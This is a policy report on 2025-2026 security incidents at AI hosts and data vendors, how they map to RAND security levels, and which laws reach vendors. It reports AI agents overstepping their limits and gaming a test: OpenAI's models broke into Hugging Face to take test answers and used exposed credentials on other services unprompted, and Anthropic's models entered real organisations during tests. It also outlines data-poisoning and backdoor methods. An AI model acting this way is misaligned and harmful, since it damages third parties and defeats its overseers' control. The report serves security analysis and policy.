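Information exposed in the Mercor breach reportedly helped a small group of outsiders find and use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg reported that one member of the group had credentials through work for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online location partly from the exposed information.

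Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. As with the leaked xAI key, this was unauthorised use of a model and not a theft of weights.

Bloomberg relied partly on an unnamed source for these details, and the link to Mercor is less certain than the access itself. If the link is real, this is the clearest known use of anything from the breach against a frontier developer, and it did not involve training methods. A naming pattern or web address that would look harmless in a list of stolen files was apparently enough, with a contractor's login, to reach one of the most restricted models in the world. Neither would have been much use alone, so minor weaknesses at two vendors could combine into a more serious one.

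### Documents that anyone could open

Scale AI exposed its customers' instructions without being hacked. In June 2025, *Business Insider* found that it could open thousands of pages of the company's project documents in 85 Google Docs, which Scale had left readable to anyone with the link. The documents covered work for Google, Meta and xAI, and some were marked "confidential". Other files contained contractors' names and email addresses, with notes about who might be cheating.

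These documents reveal more about how frontier models are trained than anything published from the Mercor breach. Manuals for Google's chatbot, then called Bard, described what Google thought was wrong with Bard's answers and how contractors should improve them. Documents for an xAI project included hundreds of prompts meant to make xAI's model better at conversation. A competitor could have learned each company's priorities and copied some of the exercises, but it wouldn't have learned how to build the underlying model.

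The Bard manuals also show that such knowledge can go out of date quickly. Google had renamed Bard in February 2024, more than a year before the journalists found the documents. A competitor who read the manuals in 2025 would have learned about weaknesses Google had probably fixed, but one who found the links earlier could have used the manuals while they were current. Scale responded by turning off public sharing and starting an investigation. There was no sign of a break-in, and shared links like these may not leave a useful record of who read what.

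### Has a competitor gained anything?

No public evidence shows that a frontier developer improved a model with material from Mercor or Scale. The closest case to a competitor benefiting is a dispute between the two vendors. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes Scale's claim that a departing executive, Eugene Ling, downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. Some allegedly set out Scale's strategy for a large customer. The allegation involved an insider rather than a breach, and the supposed gain was commercial, since a vendor that knows what a customer wants to buy can make it a better offer.

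OpenAI's break with Scale may be only weak evidence that developers fear what their vendors know. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the break days after Meta invested in Scale and hired its founder. A developer would have good reason not to send its instructions to a company partly owned by a rival. But OpenAI was already reducing its work with Scale, which supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, so the investment may have had little to do with the break.

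The lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, because stolen training material is harder to detect than stolen weights. When someone publishes stolen weights, the owner can compare the files. If a rival's model suddenly gets better at reviewing contracts, the rival could have used a stolen rubric or hired 200 lawyers of its own, and the owner can't tell which from the model's answers.

There are better reasons to think any gain has been modest. An established American developer that bought stolen files from Lapsus$ would risk criminal charges and a very expensive lawsuit to get instructions it could write itself. Its researchers have often worked at the companies they would be stealing from. It can also study the other company's released model, for example by giving it a contract to review and observing how it does so. A young or foreign company with plenty of computing power but little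 experience training models might gain more and worry less about American courts.

A breach at a data vendor can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its model and sometimes exactly how it grades the results. I think this risk justifies strict protection for a small number of projects, such as those that use an unpublished training method or cover dangerous subjects like biological weapons. The risk is a weak reason to apply the higher insight levels to every batch of graded answers. At Mercor, the best-documented harm is the theft of contractors' personal data, which insight levels aren't designed to prevent.

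### From theft to poisoning

Someone who knows how a developer chooses and checks its training data might try to corrupt that data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. One aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. Unlike the theft of Cursor's agent traces, poisoning requires the attacker to change the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover such tampering only where it affects secrecy.

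An attacker may need to poison only a few hundred training examples to corrupt a model. In a 2025 experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues made language models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared by putting about 250 poisoned documents into their initial training data. The number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But data vendors mostly supply material for later stages of training, which may be harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that to plant a general-purpose backdoor through human preference ratings, an attacker had to corrupt roughly 5% of them.

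Five percent of a project with 20,000 ratings is 1,000 ratings, which one grader could produce in about a month at ten minutes each. The difficulty is getting these ratings past the checks. A stolen grading guide would help, because the attacker could write examples that follow every rule the reviewers apply and still contain the trigger. Stolen details of how a vendor screens its experts would help an attacker get hired. But the attacker would still not know whether the developer had kept the examples, or for which model.

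An attacker who can change the instructions doesn't have to submit bad ratings. According to *Business Insider*, anyone with the link could edit some of Scale's documents. A stranger could have quietly changed a rule, and honest contractors who followed it would have produced the bad ratings. Reviewers working from the same document would have approved them.

I know of no evidence that anyone tried to poison training data at Scale or Mercor. Mercor has confirmed that its intruder downloaded data, and its public statements don't mention altered files. The attackers seem to have wanted money, and it is hard to demand a ransom for a poisoned model that might misbehave a year later. But they reached Mercor by tampering with software that its engineers trusted, so they had the skills to tamper with data too. A developer that used data from Mercor's systems in late March 2026 would be wise to compare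 that data with an earlier copy, even if the developer isn't worried about who has read it.

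## Which attackers get in, and what protection would have stopped them?

Most of the people known to have broken into AI vendors in 2026 were after money, and controls at RAND's first two security levels (SL1 and SL2) would probably have prevented or contained more than half of the main incidents. Several of the cases that came closest to model weights would have required SL3 controls. Fireworks, Mercor, Together AI and Hugging Face don't blame a government in their accounts of their break-ins, but a competent intelligence service would try hard to hide its involvement.

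### Criminals who steal access to models

Providers of commercial models bill each request to the owner of the key used to make it. In LLMjacking, a thief uses a stolen key or cloud login to run requests at the victim's expense, without copying any weights.

*The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated. According to its main figures, quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off access. These are probably among the worst cases, since a company with a small bill has less reason to call in Mandiant. Most attackers started with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group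 used a fake portal to trick people into handing over an active session token, which let the group in without a password or second factor.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims were billed for AI services they had never used, because attackers had enabled them. In one case, the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. One attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid controls, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

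The thieves often resell the access. Sugue describes a service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. Covering that bill would take nearly 17,000 monthly payments of $60. Because the thief doesn't pay it, even 500 subscribers would bring in $30,000 a month, less whatever the stolen keys cost. Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing.

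The groups that break in often leave others to sell the stolen access. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes these sellers, called "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access behind a gateway. An attacker who finds a vendor's keys can therefore profit from them without knowing anything about AI.

LLMjacking can lead to other thefts because the attackers search the victim's code and databases for more credentials. Greig reports that Fireworks says its breaches were part of this wave of attacks. Criminals sometimes steal models too. SecurityBrief describes a healthcare case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to publish them unless the victim paid. Criminals can thus make money from weights without running them, so it is less safe to assume that financially motivated intruders at a host would ignore the weights.

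Several precautions against LLMjacking are cheap. A company can cap its spending, limit each key to certain models and require a login method that phishing can't bypass. A cap of $5,000 a day would have reduced a one-day loss of $100,000 by 95%, even if every other defence had failed.

### AI agents that attack companies

A group of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The group included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went in to get them.

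The agents got in with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in Hugging Face's automatic dataset processing let it run code on a company machine. The agents took control of the machine, collected cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face had disclosed that they reached internal datasets and service credentials, and OpenAI says they also took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. Neither company has reported a theft of weights.

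Wiz had got into Hugging Face in a similar way in 2024, using a model file that contained hidden instructions. A company whose business is accepting files from strangers can't stop accepting them, so it has to assume that some are malicious and limit what they can access.

The agents also used computing power belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out machines for AI work. In *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, which are isolated spaces for running programs. Modal says the agents didn't compromise its own platform. The public accounts mention no stolen customer data, so this was closer to LLMjacking than to a data breach, although the agents used the customer's machines rather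 than its models.

OpenAI found that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. No one had told the models to find or use these credentials. The models relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read what was in the other two. Wiz's search of the Forbes AI 50 had shown that such credentials were easy to find.

Criminals have begun to use agents as well. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, thought to be financially motivated, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems.

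### Researchers inside Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outsiders to test its systems and report flaws. The agents went in through third-party software for sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

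Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of systems, but says Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible.

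*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to its suppliers' business software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the attack. That makes Cathedral's agents look less impressive, but it also makes the suppliers look worse, because their software took only half a day to break into.

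Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral, a startup that investors value at $1.4 billion, sells security and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic has reason to reassure its customers. Neither has named the software or the flaws, so it isn't clear whether the weak suppliers were young AI firms or long-established companies.

### Would anyone know about a state-backed theft?

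State-backed attackers in public reports mostly use AI models rather than break into the companies that hold them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* describes how hackers used Claude against other organisations in a campaign that investigators attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. Techzine mentions another group linked to China, UNC6508, that runs open-weight models on hijacked computers so that no commercial provider can monitor it.

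A government has little reason to steal from a typical hosting firm, because the firm's customers mostly fine-tune models that anyone can download. It has more reason to steal closed frontier weights or a data vendor's grading instructions, and the lack of publicly known cases isn't good evidence that these are safe.

Suppose governments had broken into five AI vendors, and each break-in had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now. The chance that all five would still be secret is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone who first thought five break-ins and none were equally likely should still put the chance of five at about 25% after hearing of none. One in five is a guess, but the true figure could well be lower. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders are staying undiscovered for longer, partly because espionage groups prefer quiet, long-term access.

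Victims can fail to notice an intruder, even one that isn't a spy. According to The Record, Anthropic found that its own models had entered three real organisations during tests, and none of the organisations had noticed. GovTech reports that in one case the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Companies may also keep quiet about intrusions they discover. In 2023 a hacker, whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual, got into the company's internal messaging system. The public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it more than a year later.

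RAND faced the same lack of evidence. It included a few advanced attack methods because several experts said that states had used them, although the proof wasn't public. An official quoted by Tangermann argued that if a new startup could get into Anthropic, China might not be far behind. That is a reasonable worry about what China could do, but it isn't evidence that China has gotten in.

### Matching the incidents to RAND's levels

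For each incident, the table gives the lowest RAND security level that includes a control that should have prevented the attack or contained it early. It also gives the weakest class of attacker that could probably have carried out the attack, so the actual intruder may have been more capable. A question mark means that important facts are missing or that RAND's rules fit the case poorly. RAND wrote its controls to protect model weights, but many of these companies lost something else.

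| Incident | First failure | Weakest sufficient attacker | Lowest adequate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Scale AI, 2025; 302.ai, 2026 | Data open to anyone with the address | OC1 | SL1 |
| Modal's customer, 2026 | A service that let strangers run code | OC1 | SL1 |
| xAI key and the token Wiz found, 2025 | Working credentials in public code | OC1 | SL2? |
| LLMjacking cases, 2026 | Exposed or stolen cloud credentials | OC2? | SL2? |
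| Together AI, 2026 | A coding agent published a credential | OC2? | SL2? |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Misused internal credentials | OC2? | SL2? |
| Mercor, 2026 | A malicious version of LiteLLM | OC3 | SL2? |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Flaws in third-party software | OC2? | SL2? |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | A break-in at a cloud supplier | OC3? | SL3? |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A dataset that could run code | OC3? | SL3? |
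| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Misuse of a contractor's login | OC3 (insider) | SL3? |
| Mistral, 2024 | A leak by a customer's employee | OC3 (insider) | SL3 |
| Wiz's tests of Hugging Face and Replicate, 2024 | Weak separation between customers | OC2? | SL3 |

Any working login would have kept strangers out of the open databases and the Modal customer's sandboxes, and SL1 already requires two-factor authentication for sensitive access. It is less clear which level would have stopped the attacks that used leaked keys, because software normally uses a key without a second factor. SL2 adds outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws and an on-call response team. Those measures might not have prevented the xAI leak, but with them in place the key should not have kept working for two months after GitGuardian's warning. At Together AI, the stolen samples were in a Hugging Face repository, but SL2 allows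 extra copies only inside a company's own network.

SL2's physical security keys would stop attackers from using many stolen passwords, including some used for LLMjacking. They wouldn't necessarily stop someone with a stolen session token or a key issued to a machine. Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got its internal credentials, so it's also unclear whether physical keys would have stopped its first break-in.

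The security level needed to limit a breach can be lower than the attacker's class, as the Mercor case shows. TeamPCP compromised several software projects in turn, which looks like the work of an OC3 group, and SL2 is not guaranteed to keep such a group out. But the intruder was in Mercor's systems for up to six days, and the round-the-clock cover that SL2 requires should have shortened that. Preventing the break-in might have required SL3's rule that suppliers match their customer's security, which Mercor could hardly have enforced on the maintainers of a free library.

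SL2's checks on suppliers might have caught the flaws in Anthropic's business software, though nobody outside the two companies can judge that until they disclose the flaws. Anthropic says the stronger protection around its weights held. The SL3 rule on suppliers would also have covered Fireworks' cloud provider. At Hugging Face, on-call staff might have interrupted the agents over the weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day. But agents can collect credentials very quickly, so a second independent barrier, as SL3 requires, seems safer.

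The Mythos and Mistral cases need more protection than SL2 provides because SL2 doesn't address insiders. The group that used Mythos may have had little hacking skill, but one member had a contractor's login. According to Tech Brew (2026), the group told Bloomberg they got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. The Mistral entry is more certain because SL3 wouldn't have let the customer hold the weights. SL3 also forbids keeping weights on machines shared with other organisations, which rules out the arrangement Wiz exploited in 2024.

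Eight of the 13 rows require SL2 or less, and none clearly requires SL4 or SL5, which suggests that the main problem is missing basic protections. But the SL3 rows include Mistral, the one case here in which outsiders certainly got a leading developer's weights, and the tests in which Wiz could probably have reached other customers' private models. A vendor that holds closed weights therefore can't take much comfort from most attackers' use of easier methods.

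The count also favours the lower levels in two ways. First, clumsy attackers are more likely to get caught, and so to appear in the table. Second, an attacker who is blocked at one point may try another, as Cathedral apparently did, so a company that had fixed the first failure in its row might still have been breached a month later.

### What cheap attackers do to the basics

The Hugging Face intrusion seems to weaken the link RAND draws between an attacker's skill and the number of people involved. The attack combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws and left more than 17,000 events in the company's logs. In 2024, such an attack would probably have required a professional team. OpenAI expects similar incidents to become more common as models improve.

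Automation also shortens the time that a mistake can safely go unnoticed. Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026, and Techzine reports that these recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. One attacker can account for many sessions, so the figure doesn't show how many attackers there were, but it suggests that an exposed AI service will soon be attacked. The thieves who took Dragos's decoy keys tested some of them within hours. SL2 allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems, which seems long when attackers move this fast.

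So some controls that RAND reserved for SL3 now belong among the basics, such as faster updates, limits on how much data can leave and a second barrier behind the first. Short-lived keys and spending caps belong there too. Other SL3 controls are no more urgent than before. For example, screening staff every six months defends against disloyal employees, and cheap AI agents don't make a host's employees less loyal. Moving individual controls down to SL2 would make more sense than requiring all of SL3 from every vendor.

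Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and its analysis agents finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. But the commercial models it first tried were unusable for the analysis because their safety filters couldn't distinguish attack material submitted by an investigator from a real attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. A 150-person data vendor may lack the hardware or staff to do that, in which case it would have to arrange in advance for an outside firm to provide the service.

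## Do present laws and laboratory policies reach vendors?

Laws written for frontier AI put nearly all their duties on developers, which may then have to impose those duties on hosts and data vendors by contract. Privacy and general cybersecurity laws bind many vendors directly, but most of these laws concern personal data. In the United States, if a host loses a customer's fine-tuned model or a data vendor loses a developer's grading guide, a contract may be the only thing that requires the company to tell the owner.

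| Text | Whom it binds | What they must protect | Attackers it names | Copies at vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Unreleased weights and the infrastructure that holds them | Ten professionals with up to €1 million; insiders | Included, but the developer is responsible |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Unreleased weights | None in particular | Not mentioned |
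| US defence act, section 1513 | Companies with defence contracts for AI, once the rules exist | Weights, code, methods and development data | Highly capable cyber attackers | Included if the vendor has its own defence contract |
| Developers' own policies | The developer | Mainly weights | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect those models and their physical infrastructure. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google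 signed the safety and security chapter, while Meta refused.

The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If the Commission does not change the threshold, the chapter could eventually apply to startups that train their own large models, though not to those that only host them.

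The Code's signatories must defend against attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 class, so the Code in effect requires something near SL3. Signatories must also defend against insiders, which here include AI models that copy their own weights.

The Code covers copies of weights wherever they are, because it doesn't limit its security measures to the developer's own machines. A signatory must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only in temporary memory. Background checks extend to contractors who could read or change the weights or who manage access to them. A developer that sends a closed model to a hosting firm therefore has to register the host's copies and get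 the host to meet the same standard. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The Code is still more permissive than RAND's SL3, which doesn't allow any third-party service to have the weights.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. That would probably exempt most of the fine-tunes on a host's machines, even if the owners of those fine-tunes counted as providers.

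The Code protects training data much less than weights. Signatories must check the data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage, but none of the listed security measures requires them to keep it secret. The Code therefore might not cover an attacker who copied all of a data vendor's grading guides, though it would cover one who poisoned the vendor's examples.

If someone takes a model's weights, a developer that has signed the Code must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of finding out. It must also report unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, so it can't wait for proof that they were copied. If the "incomplete models" at Fireworks had included a signatory's unreleased frontier model, the developer would probably have had to report the breach. But its five days would have started only when it learned of the breach, and the Code sets no deadline for a host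 to tell the developer.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October and was still assessing their answers in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could start in December or January. Legal experts question whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

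Hugging Face, a host, was one of the victims. The Commission is asking what the developers' models did. Under the rules for advanced models, it cannot fine a host for weak security unless the host is also the provider of such a model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. One stated aim of the law is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

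SB 53's duties fall on companies that train frontier models, so even the largest young vendors can fall outside it. Fireworks may well pass the revenue threshold in 2026, but it would still have no duties under the law unless it had trained a frontier model itself. Holding other firms' models, even thousands of them, doesn't make a company a "frontier developer".

Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law does not specify a security level or a class of attacker. A thief at a hosting firm would presumably be an external party, but the developer decides whether its framework covers the copies the host holds.

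SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises in its framework to hold its hosts to its own standard must do so. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can withdraw the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact details to protect its security, so a host's other customers may never learn what the developer promised.

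Under California's incident rule, unauthorised access to frontier weights, or their theft, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone stole a complete closed frontier model from a hosting firm, the developer would normally not have to report it to California until the theft had hurt somebody. The EU's five-day rule applies even if nobody has been hurt.

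Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to settle for something narrower than his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied directly to some hosts by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. But these duties addressed the danger from customers, not the protection of customers' models.

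Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the security of unreleased weights among the subjects a large developer's framework must cover.

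The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about theft. It would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even without any injury. Davis Polk, another law firm, says Hochul approved the bill on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law based on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

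### The American defence act

Congress has gone further than the states in one respect, by naming storage and hosting alongside development and deployment in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The section covers weights, source code, details of training methods, and the data used to develop a system, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). That includes almost everything belonging to a developer that a host or data vendor might hold.

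The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what the government's national security systems have, with priority for the most capable AI. But they don't have to apply to every contractor. The Secretary of Defense must fit the rules to the work each company does and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

Section 1513 applies only to AI that the Department of Defense acquires, and only to companies with a contract or other agreement with the department. If the department buys a model from a developer that paid a data vendor for graded answers, those answers are covered data, but the vendor isn't a covered company unless it has its own agreement with the department. The department could require the developer to pass the duties on to the vendor, as defence contracts often do, but section 1513 doesn't require this.

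The provision also does not bind contractors immediately. Enacted in December 2025, it orders the department to write a security framework and then change its purchasing rules. It required a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework or the new rules. A separate provision, section 1512, covers the department's own AI security policy and required a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

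Ferraro calls section 1513 an important first in *CMMC for AI*, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists it among the act's successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The section comes closer than anything else in American law to the view that an asset should be protected wherever it is held. How much it will help depends on the rules the department has to write and on how many vendors sell to the department.

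### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of leading AI companies. It found that every policy it studied included a commitment to secure model weights as models approached dangerous capabilities. A developer's less capable models may therefore get less protection, which seems reasonable. Material other than weights gets little attention in these policies.

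Anthropic came closest to covering vendors in its 2025 policy. Its ASL-3 standard required it to document how its models would meet the requirements even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, so the standard covered copies on rented machines. But in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process weights. That group might include some administrators at cloud providers, who are among the people best placed to copy a model.

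In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A developer can change its promises much faster than a legislature can change a law, so it may agree on strict terms with a host one year and ask for different terms the next.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field. This includes supply chain security, but the framework lets the company decide the terms for particular suppliers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for models that could speed up AI research. It also argues that one company's precautions are worth much less if its competitors don't take them. This applies to vendors too, since several developers may use the same one.

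Rented machines matter more to Anthropic and OpenAI than to Google, which runs most of its models in its own data centres. OpenAI has rented computing from CoreWeave, and Anthropic has arranged for Fluidstack to build data centres for it. Both suppliers were founded in 2017. A young company can therefore operate the data centres that run frontier models even if, unlike Fireworks, it doesn't host models as a service. The developers' commitments on weights matter most at such companies.

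The policies do much less for training data. A commitment to protect weights doesn't stop a data vendor from leaving a grading guide in a publicly accessible document, and it only partly addresses contractors' access. The people who reportedly used Claude Mythos through a contractor's login in April 2026 didn't need to copy any weights. A developer can limit contractors' logins under its ordinary security rules, but the public can't check those rules against a published promise.

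### Laws that bind vendors for other reasons

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds vendors directly, even when they only process personal data for a customer. A vendor must have security appropriate to the risk and tell its customer of a breach without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator if the breach could put people at risk. The vendor needs the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another supplier, which must accept the same data protection duties. No frontier AI law requires duties to protect model weights to be passed on to suppliers in this way.

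American states also require companies to report breaches of personal data. In California, a company that holds such data for someone else must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Residents can sue for roughly $100 to $800 each if poor security exposed certain unencrypted information, such as passport numbers. If all 5,000 contractors at the imaginary data vendor lived in California, it could owe them between $500,000 and $4 million. The vendor would not owe similar damages for losing its most valuable customer's grading guide unless the contract required them.

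The EU's NIS2 directive may matter more to hosts than any AI law. It requires cloud computing services with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in revenue to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, whether or not they hold personal data. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Under the Commission's detailed rules for cloud services, a suspected malicious breach of customers' data can by itself count as significant, and the theft of model files might well qualify. The directive probably covers a host that rents scalable computing to European customers, but it is less clear whether it covers one that sells only the outputs of a fixed set of models.

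Trade secret law mainly gives the owner a claim against the thief. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. EU law has a similar test. Weights, rubrics and training methods can all qualify, and so can the fine-tuned part of a model, even if the base model is public.

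The test gives owners a reason to be careful about vendors. A developer could find it hard to convince a court that a grading guide was still a secret if it shared the guide without confidentiality terms, or did nothing despite knowing that its vendor kept such guides in public documents. A developer with a good contract and an honest but careless vendor is in a stronger position. But winning a case against an unidentified criminal is of little use, and a claim against the vendor would probably rest on the contract.

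### A host of fine-tuned public models

Suppose an intruder copies a law firm's contract-reading adapter from the imaginary 300-person host, which has no defence contracts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the host, because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

The law firm is also very unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A third of 10²⁵ is more than a million times as many.

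The host has privacy duties if the thief takes files containing personal data, such as the contracts used to train the adapter. It may also have to report the theft under NIS2 if it serves European customers. Otherwise the law firm depends on its agreement with the host, which for a small customer is probably the host's standard terms. If the host is entirely American and the thief takes only the adapter, the host may not have to notify any regulator.

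This gap matters much more to the law firm than to the public. A duty to tell the owner would deal with much of the harm, since the firm could then warn clients and watch for a copy.

Suppose the same host accepts a closed frontier model from a large developer that has signed the EU Code. The developer must register the copy, encrypt it and arrange background checks for some of the host's staff. Its published framework may add duties under California law. If the host fails, the Commission and California can act against the developer, but the host is accountable mainly to the developer. This arrangement may work if the developer inspects the host carefully, but otherwise a regulator may learn of the weakness only after the weights are stolen.

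### A data vendor with frontier customers

The hypothetical data vendor's clearest legal duties are to its contractors. It must protect their passports and bank details and notify them if someone steals the data, although the exact duties depend on where the contractors live. These laws would have applied to Mercor even if it had never worked for an AI company.

Most of what the vendor holds for frontier developers falls outside those laws. A rubric for judging contracts contains no personal data, so its theft doesn't trigger a breach notice. The EU Code requires the developer to look for tampering in the graded answers, but it doesn't require the vendor to guard them. The Code's rule on background checks doesn't cover the graders either, because they can't read the weights. If the developer can identify who took the rubric, trade secret law may let it sue them.

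The vendor may also have logins to an unreleased model so that its graders can test it. The EU Code's general security commitment includes risks from "unauthorised access", so the developer has to consider misuse of those logins, but most of its detailed measures concern access to the weights. A contractor who lends a login to a friend could cause the same kind of incident that happened with Mythos, and the vendor would have no duty under the frontier laws to report it.

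The legal gap is therefore wider at data vendors than at hosts. The most dangerous asset a host could hold is a closed frontier model, and the developer's legal duties still cover it there. A vendor's most sensitive asset may be an unpublished training method, which neither the EU Code nor the state laws require anyone to keep secret. This gap matters most for the few projects sensitive enough to need strict protection.

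### Proposals to close the gap

California is considering the broadest change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations from a state agency, published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", require independent verification during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting.

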